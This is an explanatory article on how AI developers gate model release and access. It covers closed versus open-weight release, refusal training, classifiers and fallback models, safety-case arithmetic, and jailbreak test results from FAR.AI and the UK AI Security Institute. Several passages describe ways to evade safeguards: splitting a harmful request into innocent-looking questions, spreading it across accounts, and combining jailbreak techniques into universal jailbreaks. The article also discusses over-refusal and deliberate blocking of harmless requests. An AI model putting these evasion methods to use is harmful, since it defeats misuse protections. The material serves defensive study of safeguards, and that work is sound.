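# Access gates for releasing AI models: who operates, audits and repairs them

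## What is a release gate, and how do closed and open release differ?

A release gate is any condition that must be met before people can use an AI model or one of its abilities. For example, the developer may have to run safety tests before launch, a customer may have to prove who they are, or an automated filter may check each question and block some of them. Developers build these gates because the same ability can often be used for both good and harm. A model that helps an engineer find a security hole in a company's software can also help an intruder find it.

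Software engineers use the phrase in a narrower sense. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), release gating is the step between training and deployment. A team runs benchmarks and adversarial tests on a candidate version of a model, compares the results with thresholds it has chosen, and either puts the version into production or holds it back. But many of the controls that keep dangerous abilities from the wrong people operate later, while the model is in use, so it helps to name the two stages separately.

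### Decision gates and access gates

A decision gate applies once, when an organisation decides whether and how to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from a policy that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since changed. Under that policy, staff tested a new model against set levels of dangerous capability and wrote a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and told the board before going ahead.

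An access gate applies to each user or each request for as long as the model is in service. Identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and filters on questions and answers are access gates.

The decision to release a model often depends on the access gate that will operate after launch. Anthropic's policy allowed a release if the model's capabilities were well below the danger thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold but the company had put the required safeguards in place. In the second case, the model's safety depends on how well those safeguards work. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for high-impact systems, makes this link explicit. Independent safety and security approvers sign a release record that has an expiry date and names the monitoring and rollback arrangements. Once the model is running, a separate layer screens requests, and bad monitoring results can trigger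 restrictions or a rollback.

### What the developer keeps after launch

A developer's ability to run an access gate depends on who holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the model's weights, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API). A restricted release is a closed release open only to vetted users. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

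Closed and open release each come in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can touch to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. Many developers of closed models give up a little control by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. This can override the model's safety training even when the customer intends no harm (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

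Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). In June 2026, it released one model in two ways. It gave the general public Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) described them.

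The table sets out what a developer can still do once a model is out.

| After launch, can the developer… | Closed release | Restricted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch how people use it? | Yes, on its own service | Yes, and it has vetted the users | Not on copies that others run |
| limit what users ask, or how often? | Yes | Yes | Only on a service it runs itself |
| revoke one user's access? | Yes | Yes | No, once the user has a copy |
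| patch a weakness for everyone? | Yes | Yes | No; users choose whether to install a new version |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | It can take down its own download page, but existing copies still work |

Anthropic used several of these powers within a month. Three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

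If the weights had been published, the developer would have had no way to cut off access. Anyone running a copy can trivially disable filters that sit outside the model, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes, and nobody can recall the copies. The same paper puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the powers in the right-hand column matter for abilities close to the frontier.

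Developers publish weights anyway because outside researchers can then examine the model directly, a hospital or a bank can run it without sending data to anyone, and small firms and poorer countries can build on work they could never have paid for. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) fully acknowledge these benefits but stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has published. This favours releasing a model in stages, as the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

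### Safeguards, and the question they cannot settle

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, and the most important of these is the classifier, a smaller automated system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful.

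A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, which is why testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute look for it in particular.

A harder problem, even for a classifier that nobody could trick, is that the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. Suppose a small shop's website runs on software with a known flaw. The woman who maintains the site asks a chatbot how an attacker would exploit the flaw, to find out whether the shop is exposed. A thief who wants the shop's customer records types the same sentence. Letting the answer through helps the thief, but blocking it may leave the shop open to attack. Her saying that she maintains the site wouldn't distinguish her from the thief, because he could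 say the same.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls the two errors over-refusal and under-refusal, and argues that analyzing content alone cannot avoid both, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. An attacker can exploit this by breaking a plainly harmful request into a series of questions, each of which a legitimate user might ask.

A developer without reliable information about its users has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic chose the first for Fable 5, setting its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. The June repair produced more false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) in routine coding and debugging. Wybitul would instead use evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or a professional certificate,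 which is much harder to fake than a claim made in a chat. The paper's title overstates what the scheme can do, because Wybitul presents it as a high-level proposal, and a certificate shows that someone is qualified but not what they will do with the answer.

### Authorised and unauthorised bypass

An authorised bypass is when someone with the authority to make exceptions lets a vetted user past the gate. The woman who runs the shop's site uses one if she passes a check and gets her answer. Mythos 5 is a large-scale example. Authorised bypasses usually take the form of trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards.

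An unauthorised bypass gives an attacker access to the same abilities without permission. The attacker might use a jailbreak, or steal a vetted user's password or API key and get in even if every classifier works as designed. They could also steal the weights, which would give them the same access as an open-weight release, possibly to a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

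Each vetted account with an authorised exception is a way past the safeguards, so it must be protected too. Its security depends partly on people the developer does not employ.

### Four jobs

A gate needs an operator to choose what it blocks, run it and watch the results. It also needs an auditor to check whether it does what the operator claims. Someone must decide who may bypass the gate and on what evidence. When a jailbreak is found, someone must repair the gate and confirm that the repair works.

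One organisation can operate, audit and repair a gate, but often several share the work. In the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic operated the classifiers, researchers at Amazon revealed a weakness in them, and Anthropic repaired them. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government had approved it.

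An open-weight release spreads the same jobs across many parties. Each person or organization that runs a copy operates its gate and may choose not to have one. The original developer can write a repair but cannot install it on other people's machines.

### History of the idea

The modern argument about release began in February 2019, when the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version. A medium version followed in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between stages left time to study risks and benefits as model size increased.

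OpenAI's partners used the time to test GPT-2. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible its output was, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI released the full model because the difference was small and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It presented the exercise as a test case for developers of more powerful systems.

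Although the weights were held back, several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One announced that he would publish his copy in defiance. Opinion on the gradual release was mixed. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the approach but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

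GPT-2's release went through a series of decision gates, but no access gate controlled how people used the released models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a similar criticism, that the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and that nothing prevented users from modifying them. Its alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without learning enough to rebuild or alter it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from removing the use controls. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example. Customers reached it through an API, and OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case. OpenAI could also see who broke the rules and cut off their access.

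Critics can fairly say that this arrangement concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane answered that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies would have to set rules for access to give people that say. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the developer decides the terms of access until such rules exist.

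Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes a route from one level to another. Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice, which a developer could combine with hosted or downloadable models, but warned that it was unreliable for downloads because approved users can pass the files on. Staged release can also fail, as it did for the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer released a hosted version.

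In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described proposals to make users prove their credentials before accessing a model's dual-use abilities as "currently hypothetical". Less than two years later, Anthropic was running a restricted release based on that principle.

In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues separated release from access. A release decision determines whether a model is available, but whether people can use it also depends on how much it costs to run, how much skill it requires and how well it suits their purpose, including the languages it handles. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Meanwhile, a malicious user with no technical training can use a closed model through a simple chat window. Once another company hosts an open-weight model and sells access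 by the request, most of the cost barrier disappears, because users no longer have to run the model themselves.

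## What does a gate need in order to resist misuse?

Every safeguard on an AI model fails some of the time, so developers use several at once. An attacker then has to get past all of them, and the operator has more chances to notice the attack. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. This works only if an attacker needs a lot of time to do serious damage, which is true of only some kinds of misuse.

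### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different gates, sold at the same price. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 doesn't have the cybersecurity classifiers. Because the classifiers are separate from the weights, Anthropic could also plan a version for biologists that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

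When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a much weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of testing the model, describes a trial in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so most users rarely notice the switch.

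Anthropic also added a classifier for work on building frontier language models, because it feared speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, accepted the cyber and biology filters as consistent with the company's aims but called this one damaging. A safeguard that also holds back competitors is harder to defend as a safety measure.

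### What each layer catches and misses

In refusal training, developers give the model examples of requests it should decline, then reinforce the refusals with feedback from people or other AI systems. This works well against plainly harmful requests. With no classifiers running, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to about 97% of Anthropic's harmful test prompts, which covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. It refused only 0.03% of the sensitive but legitimate prompts. A model trained this way can also consider the whole conversation. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, Mythos 5 refused the later parts because of what its earlier answers already amounted to when combined.

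Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. An attacker can sometimes get an answer by rewording a request, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Microsoft. Someone who can fine-tune the model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo the training.

Classifiers catch some of what refusal training misses, because an attacker who gets the main model to comply still has to get past a separate system. Fable 5's cyber gate has two stages. A probe, which is a simple classifier, screens all traffic by checking the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing a request. The probe sends anything suspicious to a language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Probes use little compute and add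 little delay, but developers usually have to retrain them for each new model, and they can miss unfamiliar kinds of request. Language-model classifiers use more compute, and an attacker can sometimes evade them by spreading a task over many innocent-looking questions.

Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers mainly on long tasks, in which the model takes many steps on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible. In a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took 27 turns on average to do so. A gate that detects an attack from its overall pattern may therefore let the early steps through.

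Fallback, which sends a blocked request to a weaker model, makes a mistaken block less disruptive. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8. In the API, the request fails by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn fallback on. The woman who maintains the shop's website would still get help from a less capable model. But fallback protects only against misuse that requires abilities the weaker model lacks. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only while the classifiers catch those requests, and it doesn't establish how much harm Opus 4.8 could do. The fallback model also becomes more capable over time, and by August flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. The notice also shows attackers which wordings the classifiers catch.

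Account-level monitoring is meant to catch attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks many increasingly specific questions about exploiting software within an hour, none of which would trigger a filter on its own. Monitoring can miss someone who divides the questions among several accounts, and it can flag a researcher whose honest work follows the same pattern. Human reviewers are often better at judging unclear cases, but they are slow and have to read customers' conversations.

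Monitoring over time requires records, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train models on this data, to log each time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help staff find new jailbreaks, attacks that stretch over many requests, and false positives. They don't block anything themselves, and a patient attacker could space out requests over more than a month. Retention also reduces customers' privacy. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a business that can't allow retention can't use Fable 5.

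Suspending an attacker whom monitoring has caught achieves little if they can open a new account the same afternoon, so suspension depends on identity checks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that combines the two. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. An identity check, such as the US government's login.gov, makes it hard for a banned user to return under another name. Identity checks can fail if an attacker forges a credential or is an employee of a legitimate firm.

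Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both, but if the same disguise works on both layers, the figure could be close to 10%. This is a good reason to test safeguards together as well as separately.

### Four categories of cyber use

A classifier also needs a definition of what to block. After Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it published the definition for its cyber classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories.

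| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding an intrusion | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
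| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk dual use category is mostly the everyday work of security professionals, so the classifiers can't distinguish defenders from attackers there.

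If the woman with the shop asks for a working exploit for the flaw in her software, Fable 5 should pass the request to Opus 4.8, because it falls under high-risk dual use. Helping her fix the flaw is benign, so Fable 5 should answer that request itself. This is a reasonable compromise because she mainly needs the repair, though she may find it harder to confirm that the shop was exposed.

Anthropic's rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix a flaw if many widely available models could find it, but wants the classifiers to block the request if only Fable 5 could. The boundary therefore has to move as competing models improve, even when the request stays the same.

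### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. This margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A wide safety margin catches more harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only what the operator blocked as a precaution, not the dangerous abilities. Anthropic classed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June as a minor jailbreak of this kind, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

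The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules for what to allow and what to block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In August, the retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course, but it still passed queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unusable for professional biology research.

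Retraining can reduce false positives without simply letting more harmful requests through. In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider cyber margin because the model was more capable, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. However, Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier is not intended to block that use, so the comparison may leave out some harmless requests that it blocks on purpose.

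### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are so rare. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests would be harmful.

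In general, suppose a share p of all requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share r of these and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When misuse is very rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the rate of wrong flags than on the catch rate. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change that share, but halving the rate of wrong flags would almost double it.

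Classifiers of this kind typically give each request a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking begins. The next table shows three thresholds for the same 10 million requests, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | about 5,000 |
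| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | about 50,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | about 500,000 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks about 500,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Whether that is justified depends on how bad the harm could be and how much a wrong block hurts the user. A strict threshold makes more sense for biological weapons than for petty fraud, and when blocked users get a decent answer from a fallback model.

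The same arithmetic explains why Fable 5's cyber gate has two stages. If a probe that uses little compute worked as well as the classifier in the example, the more compute-intensive classifier would have to process only about 50,000 requests instead of 10 million. If that second stage then cleared 90% of the harmless requests it received and blocked 99% of the harmful ones, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests and 98 harmful ones, so roughly one in 50 blocked requests would be harmful.

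It also explains why a single flag is poor grounds for a ban. At one in 500, an operator who banned every flagged user would lose hundreds of innocent customers for each attacker. Waiting for several flags helps, although a security researcher will collect flags too. Ignoring repeated flags would be worse, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

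Anthropic says its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure can't be used directly in this calculation. It includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and one session can contain many requests.

### What a developer should show before launch

A developer can argue that a weak model needs no gate because it can't help anyone do serious harm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, observes that this argument becomes less convincing as a model's test results approach the danger thresholds. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

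AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirements first helps because a developer that has seen the results may be tempted to choose requirements that its safeguards meet.

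A gate's requirements come from a threat model, which describes the likely attackers, their skills and resources, and how they could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that attackers find hardest, because blocking the model's help with those steps does the most good. It found that the industry's cyber thresholds mostly concern models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or that can carry out a whole attack alone. The thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may need the help less but could do the most damage.

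Tests then measure how hard the safeguards are to beat. In the scheme by Clymer and colleagues, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the attacker's project. A red team (people paid to break the safeguards) tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many each tester obtains in a given time. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer lets them continue and adds time to their score whenever they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

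The result is an estimate of how long the safeguards would delay an attacker. Anthropic set such a target for Fable 5, expecting the model's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The target doesn't establish whether several days is enough.

A safety case has to answer that question, by connecting the test results to a level of risk. Clymer and colleagues do this with a model of how much the release would help attackers. The expected harm per year is

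R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the release adds, and the developer should launch only if the added risk is below a threshold it set in advance.

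Safeguards reduce risk by making attackers spend more time for the same chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker using an unprotected model would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and that getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days. The attacker now needs 90 days to reach the same 10% chance. If half of attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in 20 would persist for 90, the share who reach that 10% chance falls from 50% to 5%.

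A developer also needs a plan for repair, because many more people will attack the model after launch than before. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working and have it search for jailbreaks online, including any for sale. If the estimated risk were heading above the threshold, the developer would have one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They chose one month arbitrarily and tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was soon enough. For Fable 5, Anthropic promised to "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak became public, which is harder for outsiders to check than a deadline.

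The scheme describes a hypothetical developer, but companies have begun to publish similar arguments. The Frontier Model Forum cites a report on Claude 4 in which Anthropic explained why it considered the remaining risk low enough and what it had to keep doing to keep the safeguards effective. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gave its conclusions in words instead of numbers, judging the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low but still not negligible". A verbal judgment is more honest than a precise figure based on guesses, but it gives outsiders little to test.

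### Where safety cases are weakest

The biggest weakness is speed, because a repair within a month is no use against an attacker who finishes in a day. Clymer and colleagues mostly consider attacks that take weeks and need a lot of help from the model, and they concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The problem is especially serious for cyber gates, since someone who obtains a working exploit may be able to use it immediately.

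Cyberattacks also take so many forms that no set of test requests could cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If attackers can't jailbreak the model for these, they probably can't for harder or more obviously harmful tasks, though the developer would still need evidence for this inference.

Many of the numbers in the risk calculation come from expert judgement. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a given attack next year or how long they will persist. The paper calls the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is fair when the conclusion holds across a wide range of estimates. When the conclusion depends on one or two guesses, the developer should treat it with caution. Choosing pessimistic estimates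 makes the argument safer, but a developer that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms and restrict models that people could have used safely.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are also doubtful. For example, it assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack, but an easy public jailbreak would probably attract people who weren't willing to do the work before.

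A safety case of this kind also covers only the attackers in its threat model. The example considers novices with less than $30,000, and AISI's principles leave out security against model theft. Yet Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions another kind of protection: preparing society for the misuse, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. That would also help against stolen and open-weight models.

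Finally, parts of the argument depend on the developer keeping its word. In the example, the main evidence that the developer will repair the gate within a month and keep the safeguards in place is its own policies. A company that is losing customers to a less cautious competitor might change those policies. AISI recommends that developers show the full argument to outside reviewers and consider publishing a redacted version, which would at least make a broken promise easier to notice.

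## How well do gates hold when tested?

Some gates are far harder to beat than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published results from running the same attacks on models from four companies. A random search found 81 universal jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI, the UK government's testing institute, had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These results can both be true because the two teams used different attack methods and had different amounts of help.

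### Four models, the same attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and built software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

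Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

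| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

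Expertise made a big difference where the safeguards were weak. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly did best in domains where random search had already succeeded, so a developer can use a cheap automated search to find where its gate is weak.

Results were better in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found ten in biology for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the paper's biology results contradict this.

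The $58 figure is what the team spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, counting minor variants of one jailbreak as separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues also corrected for near-duplicates and estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak as $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and cover only the fees for using the model. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

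The team used automated graders to score the attacks. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. The graders checked whether the instructions were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the "successes" might be useless to an attacker.

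The leaderboard also leaves out false positives. When the team sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model began to answer, but a service that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score just as well on the chemical requests. Fable 5 was still blocking almost all biology queries that July, so its perfect score in biology came with blocking honest users too.

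### What the Minimal Standard asks for

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately low. Developers can meet it with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly.

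On these results, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 didn't. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. That seems reasonable as a first filter, since a developer that fails it has left out protection its competitors already have.

Passing shows much less, because Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take too many resources to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well against the strongest safeguards, which is where the fixed attacks failed.

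Strong safeguards on one model also help less if an attacker can switch to another. FAR.AI concludes that the accessible frontier model with the weakest safeguards largely determines how safe everyone is. This is true only if that model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, which the leaderboard doesn't measure.

### What "none found" means

Finding no working jailbreaks in a search limits how common they can be, but doesn't prove that there are none. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 1,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work and still be consistent with its result.

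The $14,000 figure rests on the same reasoning. If a universal jailbreak exists, someone searching as FAR.AI did would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The figure doesn't apply to someone who uses a better method.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before launch, and between rounds OpenAI fixed what AISI had found. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and appeared to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

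OpenAI published this on 9 July. FAR.AI tested the same model in the week starting 13 July and found nothing. FAR.AI sent fixed attacks through the ordinary API and scored the text it returned. AISI's experts could change their approach as they went, and OpenAI had given them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring system and instant feedback on what its classifiers flagged.

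Real attackers don't have that access, so they would probably need more time than AISI did. Nobody has published how much more. They can still learn something from each blocked request, but more slowly.

Results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, contrast in the same way. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either.

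OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

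OpenAI's monitoring also seems weaker in cyber than in biology. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitors caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases but only 80.6% of the harmful cyber ones. This gap fits with AISI's repeated success in cyber, though the percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic.

### Hours of expert work

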